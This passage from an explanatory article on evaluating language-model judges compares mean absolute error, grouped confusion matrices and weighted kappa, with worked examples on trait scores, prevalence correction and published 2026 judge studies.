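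Grouping affects the judge's errors in the same way. The grouped table counts a step from 0 to +1 as a mistake, but not a step from +1 to +2. Of the judge's 39 one-point errors in the table of 100 texts, grouping hides 16 and counts the other 23 in full. It also treats a rating of +1 for a −1 text the same as a rating of +2 for a −2 text, although the second is off by twice as much.

### Where to put the cuts

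The choice of cuts can change which level looks worst. Suppose a researcher counts only −2 as low and only +2 as high, and puts the other three scores in the middle. Here are the results for the same 100 texts.

| | 0 alone is middle | −1, 0 and +1 are middle |
|---|---|---|
| Exact agreement on levels | 68% | 79% |
| Best constant answer | 40% | 75% |
| Recall, low | 67% | 60% |
| Recall, middle | 47% | 84% |
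| Recall, high | 85% | 67% |

The middle level goes from the judge's worst to its best, although no scores have changed. Agreement is higher under the second grouping but much less impressive, because a judge that always answered "middle" would reach 75%.

If researchers try several groupings and report the one with the best agreement, the result will overstate how well the judge agrees with people. Medical statisticians have warned about a similar practice for decades. Altman (1991), in *Categorising continuous variables*, objected to a cancer study that had derived its cut-off from its own data, and wrote that the key point is to choose groups without examining the data. Altman and Royston (2006), in *The cost of dichotomising continuous variables*, say researchers should never search for an "optimal" cut, because doing so exaggerates the difference between groups and makes a false positive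 more likely. Their warning concerns links between a measurement and an outcome, but the same kind of selection can inflate a judge's agreement with people.

For a trait scale, the meaning of the scores is a better guide to where to cut than a fixed rule such as splitting at the median. A median split avoids the search for cut points, but the median differs between collections, so the same text could be high in one study and low in another. On the scale from −2 to +2, a 0 means that the text shows the trait in a balanced way, which is a reason to give 0 its own level. If a team plans to act on every text that scores +2, the cut belongs between +1 and +2, regardless of how it affects agreement.

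Cuts near the end of a scale need care. In *Sampling More, Getting Less*, Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026) had a language model score short texts from 1 to 10 for grammar, meaning and overall quality, and used a threshold of 9 to label them valid or invalid. On 100 texts, these labels matched human labels 80.9% of the time, with an F1 of 79.6%. The threshold put a fluent story that scored 8 in the same invalid group as one that scored 5 and had Chinese characters in the middle of an English sentence. A second model, GPT-5.4, agreed with the first on only 73.4% of the labels. A table of the original scores would show whether the two models disagreed about quality or one scored many good texts a point lower.

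### What disappears inside a level

Merging scores also removes differences in strength within each group. MacCallum and colleagues drew 50 simulated people from a population in which two measurements correlated at 0.40. The sample correlation was 0.30. Splitting one measurement at the median reduced it to 0.21, which was no longer statistically significant, and splitting both reduced it to 0.06.

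The first drop was somewhat larger than usual. For a normally distributed measurement, a median split multiplies the correlation by about 0.80 on average. The square of 0.80 is 0.64, which fits Altman and Royston's statement that a median split loses as much statistical power as throwing away a third of the data. They add that the loss can be quite small with four or five groups.

For the 100 texts, the correlation between the judge's scores and the human scores is 0.76 on the original five-point scale. Grouping the scores into low, middle and high (coded as −1, 0 and +1) lowers it to 0.70, and grouping them into high and not high lowers it to 0.57. Using three levels therefore loses some information, but much less than using two.

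MacCallum and colleagues note that one possible defence of grouping is that the differences it discards are mostly error. The full table allows a rough check. Among the texts that people and the judge both rated high, people gave 20 a score of +1 and 14 a score of +2. The judge gave +2 to 35% of the first group and 71% of the second, so its +2 carries some information about strength, which grouping discards. If the two shares had been about equal, merging the scores would have lost very little information.

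Grouping can even create an effect that isn't there. In another of MacCallum and colleagues' examples, an outcome depended on one measurement and not on a second, correlated one. An ordinary regression gave the second measurement a coefficient of zero, but after the researchers split both measurements at the median, the second appeared to have a significant effect. The first measurement still varies within each half, and the second, because it is correlated with the first, can account for some of that variation's effect on the outcome. The same problem could arise if someone grouped a judge's scores for extraversion and agreeableness, then tested which of them predicts how much readers like a text.

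Grouped tables can still be useful. *Reporting recommendations for tumor marker prognostic studies (REMARK)* distinguishes decisions, which require categories, from statistical analysis, which doesn't. For a trait judge, this means using levels to display confusions and set rules for action, and keeping the original scores for everything else.

### Correcting an estimated share

Unlike MAE, a confusion matrix can also help estimate how often people would assign a label from how often a judge assigns it. For example, if a judge labels 30% of a large set of new chatbot replies high in sycophancy, a team can use the matrix to estimate the share people would label high.

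The answer depends on two numbers from a validation set with human labels. Sensitivity is another name for recall at the high level. Specificity is the share of all other texts that the judge correctly leaves out of high. (In the table of 120 texts, they are 0.83 and 0.78.) Say the sycophancy judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.8. Its high labels then come from two sources, 90% of the replies that really are high and 20% of those that are not. With π for the true share, p for the judge's share, s for sensitivity and c for specificity:

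$$p = \pi s + (1-\pi)(1-c) \quad\Rightarrow\quad \pi = \frac{p + c - 1}{s + c - 1}$$

Here that gives (0.30 + 0.8 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.8 − 1) = 0.10/0.70, or about 14%. As a check, if 143 of 1,000 replies are high, the judge correctly labels about 129 of them high and wrongly labels about 171 of the other 857 high, for a total of 300. More than half of its high labels are wrong, even though it labels over 80% of the replies correctly.

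Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) recommend it for language model judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, and point out that the raw share can be too high or too low. The judge in the sycophancy example overstates the share of high replies when the true share is below two thirds and understates it when the true share is above that.

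MAE doesn't show whether a judge's estimate of the share of high texts should be corrected up or down. Judges A and B had the same MAE, but A labelled 44% of the texts high and B labelled 22%, when the true share was 33%.

Simpler corrections work only if the trait is as common in the new collection as in the validation set. Suppose half of the texts in the validation set were high. The sycophancy judge would have labelled 55% of them high, which is 5 points too many. Subtracting 5 points from the 30% it labelled high in the new collection gives 25%, still far above 14%. A correction based on precision raises the estimate instead of lowering it. In the validation set, 82% of the texts the judge labelled high were high, and so were 11% of the rest. Applying those rates to the new replies gives 32%. Precision depends on how common the trait is, but sensitivity and specificity can stay the same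 when that changes.

The method also works for several levels. Each of the judge's totals is a sum of the true totals weighted by the row shares, so a researcher can solve the equations for the true totals. Lee and colleagues tested this on 1,000 simulated papers with six grades and a simulated judge that favoured the middle grades.

| Grade | True count | Judge's count | Corrected count |
|---|---|---|---|
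| Strong reject | 50 | 40 | 54 |
| Reject | 150 | 127 | 150 |
| Weak reject | 300 | 322 | 280 |
| Weak accept | 250 | 312 | 265 |
| Accept | 200 | 157 | 195 |
| Strong accept | 50 | 43 | 57 |

The correction removed most of the error overall, but did little for "weak reject" and nothing for "strong accept". The corrected counts also varied more between runs than the raw counts. Six grades require many more error rates than two, and each rate needs enough human labels to estimate it. Lee and colleagues suggest merging rarely used categories before correcting, which is a further reason to group.

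### When the correction fails

The correction divides by sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 (Youden's J). When J is small, small changes in the judge's share produce large changes in the corrected share. In the sycophancy example, J is 0.7, so each extra percentage point in the judge's share adds about 1.4 points to the corrected share. If sensitivity were 0.55 and specificity 0.50, J would be 0.05, and raising the judge's share from 52% to 53% would raise the corrected share from 40% to 60%. When J is zero, the judge is equally likely to call a text high whether or not it is high, so no correction is possible.

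The formula can also give impossible answers. If the sycophancy judge labelled only 15% of the new replies high, the corrected share would be −7%, because a judge with a specificity of 0.8 should label at least 20% high even when none are. In a large collection, a result like this suggests that the judge's error rates have changed or were poorly estimated from the validation set.

Changed error rates are the more serious danger because they often leave no such sign. Chae and colleagues' legal judge had a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.97 on answers by GPT-4o. It accepted 47% of the answers from a smaller model, Exaone 3.5, when that model had the relevant documents. The correction would raise this to 54%, but that figure is right only if the judge has the same error rates on Exaone's answers as on GPT-4o's. This can't be checked with the human ratings, which covered only GPT-4o.

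*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) describes a case where correcting for a judge's errors made a comparison less accurate. Two language models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, answered biology questions, and a third model judged whether their answers were correct. Gemma was actually 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen. The judge's raw labels put Gemma 12.7 points behind, and a correction that used the same error rates for both models put it 33 points behind (95% interval 19 to 49 points behind). The judge was much worse at assessing Gemma's answers (J = 0.09) than Qwen's (J = 0.38).

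Separate error rates for each model brought the estimate close to zero, but the interval was too wide to be useful, running from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead. Another method, which relies more on the human labels when the judge is poor, put Gemma too far ahead, by about 15 points. Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model, and the difference between them, before using a shared correction. But this doesn't guarantee that the shared correction will be accurate. On mathematics questions, the two values of J were closer and their difference could have been due to chance, yet the shared correction still found a gap of 9 points between models that were almost equally accurate.

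For trait scores, the equivalent risk is a judge that handles long texts differently from short ones, or one chatbot's style differently from another's. Lee and colleagues suggest calculating a separate confusion matrix for each such group, correcting within the groups and then combining the results. This takes more human labels, and at some point those labels are better used to estimate the share directly. By their formula, if sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be at least about 0.85 before the corrected share can be more precise than a plain human estimate from the same number of labels, even if the judge scores an unlimited number of texts. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, where people choose the better of two chatbot answers, was accurate enough, though GPT-4.1-mini was on an easier benchmark.

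## How are the two measures related, and could one coefficient replace them?

A cut point is a boundary between two neighbouring scores. MAE adds up a judge's errors at every cut point on the scale, while a grouped confusion matrix keeps only the cut points that separate its levels. Many researchers instead report kappa, which corrects agreement for chance. One version of kappa is one minus the ratio of MAE to a baseline.

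### Distance as a count of cut points

The distance between any two whole scores on the scale from −2 to +2 is the number of cut points between them. If people score a text −1 and the judge scores it +1, the distance is 2, because two of the scale's four cut points (−1/0 and 0/+1) lie between those scores.

This gives another way to add up the errors. At each cut point, count the texts that the people and the judge put on opposite sides. A text with an error of 2 adds one to the count at two cut points, so the counts sum to the total error. With K for the number of levels and D_k for the share of texts on opposite sides of cut point k:

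$$\text{MAE} = \sum_{k=1}^{K-1} D_k$$

Here are the counts for the earlier table of 100 texts.

| Cut point | Judge above, people below | Judge below, people above | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2/−1 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| −1/0 | 10 | 4 | 14 |
| 0/+1 | 16 | 6 | 22 |
| +1/+2 | 10 | 5 | 15 |
| **Sum** | **40** | **17** | **57** |

The sums match the MAE of 0.57 and its split into an overshoot of 0.40 and an undershoot of 0.17. They also show that the judge had the most trouble separating 0 from +1.

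Grouping the scores into low, middle and high keeps the cut points on either side of 0, which contribute 0.14 and 0.22 to the MAE. It loses the other 0.21, which depends on the texts' exact scores within the low and high levels. From the grouped matrix alone, a reader can only work out that the MAE is between 0.36 (if all pairs of scores are as close as their levels allow) and 1.26 (if they are all as far apart as their levels allow), a range too wide to be much use.

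The other grouping from the previous section, which combines −1, 0 and +1 into one middle category, keeps the two outer cut points and loses the inner ones. The two grouped matrices together give the exact MAE (0.36 + 0.21 = 0.57), but neither is enough alone.

The same sum works when the steps of the scale are unequal, if each D_k is multiplied by the length of its step. With outer steps twice as long as inner ones, the MAE is 2 × 0.06 + 0.14 + 0.22 + 2 × 0.15 = 0.78, the same figure obtained earlier by recalculating every error. Deciding how to space a trait scale therefore means deciding how much a mistake at each cut point should count.

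### Three judges with the same MAE

Suppose people score 100 texts, 20 at each level, and three new judges, A, B and C, score them as follows.

| Human score | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | −1 | +2 | −1 |
| −1 | −2 | −1 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| +1 | +2 | +1 | 0 |
| +2 | +1 | +2 | +2 |

A always gets the direction right but confuses mild with strong. B scores every text correctly except the strongly low ones, which it scores as strongly high. This could happen if it misses one kind of sarcasm. C is one point off on four of the five levels. A and C each make 80 errors of one point, and B makes 20 errors of four points, so all three have an MAE of 0.8.

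Their grouped matrices have little in common.

| Human level | Judge A: low / middle / high | Judge B: low / middle / high | Judge C: low / middle / high |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Low** (40) | 40 / 0 / 0 | 20 / 0 / 20 | 20 / 20 / 0 |
| **Middle** (20) | 0 / 20 / 0 | 0 / 20 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 20 |
| **High** (40) | 0 / 0 / 40 | 0 / 0 / 40 | 0 / 20 / 20 |
| **Accuracy** | 100% | 80% | 40% |

The cut points explain the difference.

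| Cut point | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C | Kept by grouping? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2/−1 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.20 | no |
| −1/0 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 | yes |
| 0/+1 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.40 | yes |
| +1/+2 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0 | no |
| **MAE** | **0.80** | **0.80** | **0.80** | |

All of A's error is at the cut points that grouping removes, so A appears to have no error after grouping. Half of B's error and three quarters of C's remain. Grouped accuracy also distorts the comparison by counting an error that crosses both remaining cut points as one mistake. B's 20 errors each cross both and lower its accuracy by 20 percentage points, while C's 60 errors each cross one and lower its accuracy by 60.

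Which judge is best depends on the job. A is best for finding texts on the high side of the trait. B is best for getting the exact score, which it does four times as often as either of the others. C is poor at both jobs, but it puts the texts in roughly the right order. Its scores correlate at 0.83 with the human scores, compared with 0.80 for A and 0.24 for B.

### Kappa and its weights

Jacob Cohen introduced kappa in 1960 for two raters who sort the same items into categories. If p_o is the share of items on which they agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance, then:

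$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = 1 - \frac{1 - p_o}{1 - p_e}$$

Agreement "by chance" here means the agreement we would expect if each rater kept the same number of items in each category but the two sets of ratings were paired at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at the chance level, and negative for agreement below it.

This version treats every disagreement alike. Cohen added weights in 1968, so that distant disagreements could count for more. Let p_hj be the share of texts with human score h and judge score j, let p_h and q_j be the shares of texts that the people and the judge give each score, and let w_hj be the penalty:

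$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\sum_{h,j} w_{hj}\, p_{hj}}{\sum_{h,j} w_{hj}\, p_h\, q_j}$$

With a penalty of 1 for every disagreement, this is the original kappa. Linear weights set the penalty to |h − j|, so the top of the fraction is the MAE and the bottom is the MAE expected from random pairing:

$$\kappa_{\text{linear}} = 1 - \frac{\text{MAE}}{\text{MAE expected by chance}}$$

Quadratic weights set the penalty to (h − j)², which does the same with squared error.

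For judge A, random pairing would give an MAE of 1.6, so linear kappa is 1 − 0.8/1.6 = 0.50. The mean squared error is also 0.8, and random pairing would give 4, so quadratic kappa is 1 − 0.8/4 = 0.80. The results for all three judges are below.

| | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact agreement | 20% | 80% | 20% |
| Unweighted kappa | 0 | 0.75 | 0 |
| MAE expected by chance | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.44 |
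| Linear kappa | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| Squared error | 0.8 | 3.2 | 0.8 |
| Squared error expected by chance | 4 | 4 | 3.2 |
| Quadratic kappa | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.75 |

Unweighted kappa ranks B far above C, while quadratic kappa ranks C far above B, although C mislabels 80 texts and B only 20. Linear kappa is the same for A and B but slightly lower for C, even though all three have the same MAE. This is because C never gives a −2 and gives 40 texts a 0. Scores near the middle of the scale are closer, on average, to a randomly chosen human score. Randomly pairing C's scores with human scores would therefore produce a lower MAE than doing the same with A's or B's, so C has a harder baseline to beat.

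Unweighted, linearly weighted and quadratically weighted kappa can all legitimately be called "kappa", so a report that gives a kappa without its weights is very hard to interpret. In the earlier table of 100 texts, one judge's kappa is 0.38 unweighted, 0.58 with linear weights and 0.74 with quadratic weights.

### What a single coefficient does well

The best argument for kappa is that a judge can't get a good result by always giving the same score. Pairing a constant judge's answers with the texts at random doesn't change the amount of disagreement, so its kappa is exactly 0 with any weights. The judge that always answered +2 on the skewed collection had a lower MAE than the judge in the table of 100 texts (0.35 against 0.57), but its linear kappa is 0, compared with 0.58 for the other judge.

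Kappa also corrects for some of the inflation in agreement that comes from grouping scores. On the 100 texts, widening the middle level from 0 alone to all scores from −1 to +1 raised exact agreement on levels from 68% to 79%, while unweighted kappa went from 0.51 to 0.50. Doubling every number on the scale leaves linear kappa unchanged, because it divides one distance by another.

Its baseline is easy to beat, though. The MAE expected by chance is an average of the MAEs of constant judges, weighted by how often the judge gives each score. It therefore can't be lower than the MAE of the best constant judge, and is usually higher. For the 100 texts, the judge's error is 58% below the chance baseline of 1.35, but only 40% below the best constant judge's 0.95.

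A judge can have a respectable kappa and a worse MAE than a constant answer. Suppose 10 of 100 texts are high and the rest are low, and a judge finds eight of the high texts but also labels 12 low texts high. Its kappa is 0.46, but it makes 14 errors, while a judge that always answers "low" makes 10. The kappa correctly shows that the judge responds to the trait, but the judge's labels are further from the human ones, on average, than a fixed guess of "low".

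### When the collection changes

Kappa depends heavily on how common each score is. The sycophancy judge from the previous section correctly labels 90% of high replies and 80% of the others. Even if these rates stayed fixed, its kappa would change with the share of high replies.

| Share of replies that are high | Exact agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 85% | 0.70 |
| 14% | 81% | 0.48 |
| 2% | 80% | 0.12 |

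Kappa drops even though the judge hasn't changed, because when high replies are rare, two sets of mostly low labels agree most of the time by chance, which leaves little room to improve on chance. The drop still matters, since most of the judge's high labels are wrong when the trait is rare. But if kappa is 0.70 in one study and 0.48 in another, we can't tell from those values which study had the better judge.

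Kappa also depends on the distribution of the judge's own scores. *A formal proof of a paradox associated with Cohen's kappa* (2010) proves that, at the same level of agreement, kappa is lower for two raters who use the categories in similar proportions than for two who use them in different proportions. For example, suppose people call 70 of 100 texts high. One judge also calls 70 high, with 15 false alarms and 15 misses. Another calls only 40 high, with no false alarms and 30 misses. Both judges agree with people on 70% of the texts, but kappa is 0.29 for the first and 0.44 for the second.

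This result can reasonably be defended, because every high label from the second judge is correct. But a team that used that judge to estimate how common the trait is would get a figure 30 percentage points too low, and the higher kappa would not reveal the error. Scott's pi, an older coefficient from 1955, computes chance agreement from the two raters' pooled distributions. It gives values of 0.29 and 0.39, which are closer together than the kappas but still differ.

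### An average over cut points

Linear kappa has the same structure as MAE. Splitting a scale at one cut point produces a two-level table with its own kappa. Vanbelle and Albert, in *A note on the linearly weighted kappa coefficient for ordinal scales*, show that linear weights amount to combining all of these tables. Warrens (2011), in *Cohen's linearly weighted kappa is a weighted average of 2x2 kappas*, gives a shorter proof and concludes that linear kappa is an average of the two-level kappas, each weighted by the disagreement expected by chance at its cut point.

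For the 100 texts, the components look like this.

| Cut point | Observed disagreement | Expected by chance | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2/−1 | 0.06 | 0.164 | 0.63 |
| −1/0 | 0.14 | 0.396 | 0.65 |
| 0/+1 | 0.22 | 0.500 | 0.56 |
| +1/+2 | 0.15 | 0.290 | 0.48 |
| **All four** | **0.57** | **1.350** | **0.58** |

The judge made fewer errors at +1/+2 than at 0/+1, but its kappa is lower at +1/+2. Fewer texts lie above +1, so chance alone would produce less disagreement. A team that wants to act only on texts scored +2 should use the +1/+2 kappa of 0.48 rather than the overall figure.

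An example from Warrens shows how much an average can hide. Two pathologists classified 118 slides of cervical tissue into five levels, from negative to invasive carcinoma. Their linear kappa was 0.65. Kappa was 0.78 for separating negative slides from all others, but only 0.46 for separating carcinoma in situ and anything milder from carcinoma that had begun to invade, a distinction that probably matters a great deal to the patient. The cut point between the most severe level and the rest had little influence on the average because few slides were near it. Its weight was 0.07, compared with 0.48 for the most heavily weighted cut point.

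The result extends to three raters, where the distance is the gap between their highest and lowest scores. Ines, Paul and Ruth scored the market text 0, 1 and 2, so the distance is two cut points.

### Raising kappa by merging levels

Because kappa is an average of this kind, merging levels can raise or lower it. Merging two neighbouring levels removes the cut point between them, so overall kappa rises if the kappa at that cut point was below the average and falls if it was above. On the 100 texts, merging +1 with +2 raises linear kappa from 0.58 to 0.60, while merging −1 with 0 lowers it to 0.55.

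*Additive kappa can be increased by combining adjacent categories* (Warrens, 2015) proves a general version for scales with unequal steps. Unless the data have a special structure, merging some pair of adjacent categories will raise the coefficient and merging another pair will lower it. *Cohen's kappa can always be increased and decreased by combining categories* (Warrens, 2010) shows that merging can also raise or lower unweighted kappa in any table with at least three categories, apart from trivial cases, though the merged categories need not be adjacent.

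One of the examples there uses personality data from Cohen's 1960 paper, in which 200 pairs of parents each chose which of three descriptions best fitted their oldest child. Kappa between fathers and mothers was 0.49. Merging two of the descriptions changed it to 0.31, 0.52 or 0.56, depending on which two. The effect can be much larger with more categories and repeated merging. In a table of occupational status for 3,500 British fathers and sons, kappa rose from 0.18 with five categories to 0.41 with two. A different series of mergers lowered it to −0.28.

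A researcher who tries several groupings can therefore inflate kappa just as easily as raw agreement, even though kappa corrects for chance. Warrens doubts that it is sound to improve a scale by statistical criteria alone, since the merged categories may be more reliable but make less sense. Merging is still useful for diagnosis. If kappa rises sharply when two levels are merged, raters probably confuse them, and the rubric may need a clearer distinction between them.

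### What quadratic weights overlook

Quadratic kappa is the most common weighted version, and it is closely related to correlation. Write m_j and m_h for the average judge and human scores. If the scores are paired at random, the expected squared difference is the sum of the two variances plus (m_j − m_h)². The actual squared difference is lower by twice the covariance, which measures how far the scores rise and fall together. It follows that:

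$$\kappa_{\text{quadratic}} = \frac{2\,\text{cov}(j,h)}{\text{var}(j) + \text{var}(h) + (m_j - m_h)^2}$$

When the two sets of scores have the same mean and variance, this coefficient equals the ordinary correlation. Otherwise it is closer to zero, which makes it stricter than a correlation, but it can still be high when the raters rarely give the same score.

The earlier judge that scored all five texts one point too high had a perfect correlation. Its unweighted kappa is −0.25, its linear kappa is 0.29 and its quadratic kappa is 0.68. By a loose standard for kappa, 0.68 might pass as good agreement, even though none of the judge's scores were exact matches.

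*Some paradoxical results for the quadratically weighted kappa* (Warrens, 2012) shows that quadratic kappa can be unaffected by how many texts both raters put in the middle level. This happens when the scale has an odd number of levels and one of the raters uses them symmetrically (−2 as often as +2, and −1 as often as +1). In one set of invented tables with three levels, the number of texts that both raters put in the middle goes from 0 to 21 to 71 while the other counts stay the same. Exact agreement rises from 45% to 68% to 84% and linear kappa from 0.34 to 0.48 to 0.54, but quadratic kappa stays at 0.50.

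This follows from the formula, because symmetric human scores average 0, which reduces quadratic kappa to twice the sum of the products jh, divided by the sum of the squares of both raters' scores. A text that both raters score 0 adds nothing to either sum. The three-judge example meets Warrens's condition, since people used every level equally often. If we add 100 texts that people and judge B all score 0, B's exact agreement rises from 80% to 90%, its MAE halves to 0.4, and its linear kappa rises from 0.50 to 0.60, but its quadratic kappa stays at 0.20.

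This is a serious weakness for a trait scale whose middle score means "balanced", because a team may want to know how well a judge recognizes balanced texts. Warrens recommends linear kappa for anyone who wants to report a single index on an ordinal scale, and it seems the better default for trait scores. Quadratic weights are most justified when large errors are much worse than small ones, as in screening for strongly sycophantic replies. A team doing that screening should want judge B, which turns −2 into +2, to get a low score.

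Quadratic weights also tend to produce higher kappa values. *Cohen's quadratically weighted kappa is higher than linearly weighted kappa* (Warrens, 2012) proves that when every disagreement is between neighbouring levels, quadratic kappa is higher than linear kappa, which is higher than unweighted kappa. In practice, nearly all disagreements are often of this kind. When pairs of observers rated 100 patients' degree of handicap on six levels, linear kappa was 0.78 and quadratic kappa was 0.91.

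Optimizing for quadratic kappa may also change how a system answers. Beckham and Pal (2016), in *A simple squared-error reformulation for ordinal classification*, trained a model to grade eye disease from images. Because quadratic kappa penalizes large errors severely, they wanted "conservative" predictions, so they rounded the model's probability-weighted average grade instead of using its most likely grade. A trait judge tuned this way could give more scores near the middle of the scale, where language models' scores already tend to cluster.

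### Intraclass correlation and Krippendorff's alpha

Validations of this kind often also report the intraclass correlation, which is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the texts rather than from differences between raters or random error. It has several versions. The "absolute agreement" versions count a constant offset as error, while the "consistency" versions ignore it and would give a perfect 1 to the judge that was one point too high on all five texts.

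Quadratic kappa can be interpreted as an intraclass correlation. Blackman and Koval (1993) showed that Scott's pi and Cohen's kappa can be too, under different statistical models. Reporting an intraclass correlation beside a quadratic kappa will therefore often add little information.

Krippendorff's alpha is also one minus observed disagreement divided by expected disagreement. It calculates expected disagreement from all raters' pooled ratings, as Scott's pi does. Its main practical advantage is that it works with any number of raters and with missing ratings, so a study in which some annotators answered "cannot tell" can still use their other ratings. Researchers can choose how it measures distance. The interval version uses squared differences, and the ordinal version bases the distance between two levels on the number of ratings that lie between them, much like the measure Amigó and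 colleagues proposed.

### Two judges from 2026

In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5.4-mini to score how much of a hidden equation other models had recovered. Scores ranged from 0 for an unrelated formula to 1 for the complete structure, in steps of 0.25. Five experts scored 135 of these submissions without seeing GPT-5.4-mini's scores. The researchers used the experts' majority score for each submission, or the median if there was no majority.

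The judge matched the expert label on 66.7% of the submissions and was within one level on 98.5%. Quadratic kappa was 0.84, in the middle of the range for pairs of experts (0.74 to 0.90). The two percentages correspond to 90 exact matches, 43 submissions one level off, and two further off, so the judge's MAE was between 0.35 and 0.38 levels.

Huang and colleagues argue that exact agreement understates the judge's quality because it treats small errors the same as large ones, and that quadratic kappa is "the appropriate summary". They are right about exact agreement. But almost all the errors in their table are between neighbouring levels, and when every error is of that kind, quadratic kappa is always higher than linear or unweighted kappa. If the experts and the judge had both spread their scores evenly over four levels, errors like these would give an unweighted kappa of about 0.56, a linear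 kappa of 0.72 and a quadratic kappa of 0.85.

The even spread of scores also raises quadratic kappa. Huang and colleagues deliberately sampled about equally from the judge's score levels (merging the bottom two, because it hardly ever gave a 0), and they caution that the results describe this sample and not the benchmark's raw output. Sampling this way is sensible for checking every level, but it makes the disagreement expected by chance large. With four evenly used levels, the squared error expected by chance is 2.5. If most submissions had similar scores and the expected squared error were 1.0, the same errors would give a quadratic kappa of 0.62.

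A one-level error isn't always minor on this scale either. The step from 0.75 to 1 separates a formula with most of the new terms from one that recovers the whole law. Huang and colleagues also published the full confusion matrix, so readers can check that cut point separately.

In the second case, the average error was small but the chance-corrected coefficient was only moderate. Song, Anik and colleagues (2026), in *Ask or Answer*, built a system that corrects health misinformation in conversation. They had Mistral Large score its replies on audience alignment (how well a reply suits the user's knowledge and beliefs), personalized grounding (how clear its evidence is to that user), and tailored actionability (whether it offers suitable next steps). Three doctoral students rated 100 samples, and the researchers compared Mistral's scores with the students' average ratings. The researchers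 sorted the scores into half-point bins before computing exact agreement and Scott's pi.

| | MAE | Within half a point | Same bin | Scott's pi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audience alignment | 0.29 | 86% | 69% | 0.51 |
| Personalized grounding | 0.28 | 85% | 51% | 0.31 |
| Tailored actionability | 0.14 | 95% | 72% | 0.48 |
| Overall quality (mean of the three) | 0.23 | 87% | 73% | 0.55 |

For overall quality, an MAE of 0.23 sounds excellent, but a pi of 0.55 sounds mediocre. This is partly because pi, in its usual form, has no weights. If the human average falls just below the edge of a bin and the judge's score falls just above it, pi counts this as a complete disagreement, however close the two scores are. This probably also explains why audience alignment and personalized grounding have almost the same MAE but very different values of pi. The judge was within half a point about equally often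 on both, but its score fell in the same bin as the human average much less often on grounding.

Tailored actionability shows the effect of chance correction. It has half the MAE of audience alignment and a much higher correlation with the human ratings (0.72 against 0.50), yet its pi is slightly lower. The published figures imply chance agreement of about 46% for actionability and 37% for alignment, so the actionability scores were bunched into fewer bins. Song and colleagues conclude that the judge is a reliable proxy for human evaluation. The MAE supports that conclusion if an error of a quarter of a point is tolerable, but when scores are this bunched, a judge that always gave the same score might have an MAE nearly as low. Checking this would require the MAE of the best such judge on the same 100 samples.

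## What did the two measures show on the same personality ratings?

Molchanova and colleagues compared one judge with people using both grouped scores and MAE. The traits the judge handled well differed between the two measures. Conscientiousness was its second-best trait by grouped scores but its second-worst by MAE.

### The texts and the three comparisons

GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Omni (GPT-4o), Claude 3 Haiku and Mixtral 8x22B wrote the texts. Each prompt named one trait, set its level from 1 to 5, defined a low and a high score, and asked a question about a subject such as the writer's preferences. Answers could be at most five sentences long. The roughly 288 answers for human scoring came equally from the four models and were balanced by temperature, a setting that controls how much a model's answers vary.

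Three of the eight annotators scored each answer and highlighted the words that had pointed them to the trait. GPT-4o then judged the answers with the same instructions.

Molchanova and colleagues compared the results at three levels of detail. The coarsest is whether the judge and the annotators agree on whether the text shows the trait at all. The next compares their ratings using the four groups from the earlier grouped table (low, middle, high and "cannot tell"). The finest is the MAE between the judge's score and the annotators' average.

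| Trait | Fleiss' kappa, groups | F1, presence | F1, groups | MAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.44 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 1.05 |
| Agreeableness | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| Extraversion | 0.58 | 0.76 | 0.65 | 0.88 |
| Neuroticism | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.50 | 1.77 |

Fleiss' kappa measures how well the annotators agreed with one another, and the other three columns measure how well the judge agreed with the annotators. The F1 values are weighted averages.

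The judge did best on openness and worst on neuroticism by every measure, but the order of the other three traits depends on the measure. Agreeableness is third by group F1 but second by MAE, and its MAE is about half that of conscientiousness, which has the higher F1. Small differences in the table may mean little. If people scored each text only for the trait in its prompt, each row is based on about 58 texts, and one or two of them could account for the 0.02 gap in group F1 between agreeableness and extraversion.

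### Mismatches without a distance

Molchanova and colleagues also published weighted recall, which equals the share of exact matches. For agreeableness, the judge matched the annotators on presence for 74% of the texts and on groups for 71%. If both figures come from the same answers and any number counts as "present", then the judge and the annotators both gave a number to 3% of the texts but in different groups, and only one side gave a number to the other 26%.

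The same subtraction works for every trait.

| Trait | Same group | Both gave a number, different groups | Only one gave a number | MAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 80% | 8% | 12% | 0.44 |
| Conscientiousness | 75% | 5% | 20% | 1.05 |
| Agreeableness | 71% | 3% | 26% | 0.54 |
| Extraversion | 64% | 12% | 24% | 0.88 |
| Neuroticism | 53% | 10% | 37% | 1.77 |

These shares are estimates. If three annotators answer "low", "high" and "cannot tell", a majority agree that the trait is present, but neither group has a majority. The study doesn't explain how the researchers settled such ties.

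For every trait, most mismatches are disagreements about whether there was enough evidence to give a score. These make up 60% of the mismatches for openness and 90% for agreeableness. They lower F1 but don't affect MAE, unless someone has converted "cannot tell" into a number.

This could explain the result for agreeableness. The judge and the annotators often disagreed about whether a text showed the trait, but when both gave a score, they nearly always chose the same group. A team that wants to score every text would care about that disagreement, but a team that only uses texts with clear evidence could reasonably prefer the MAE.

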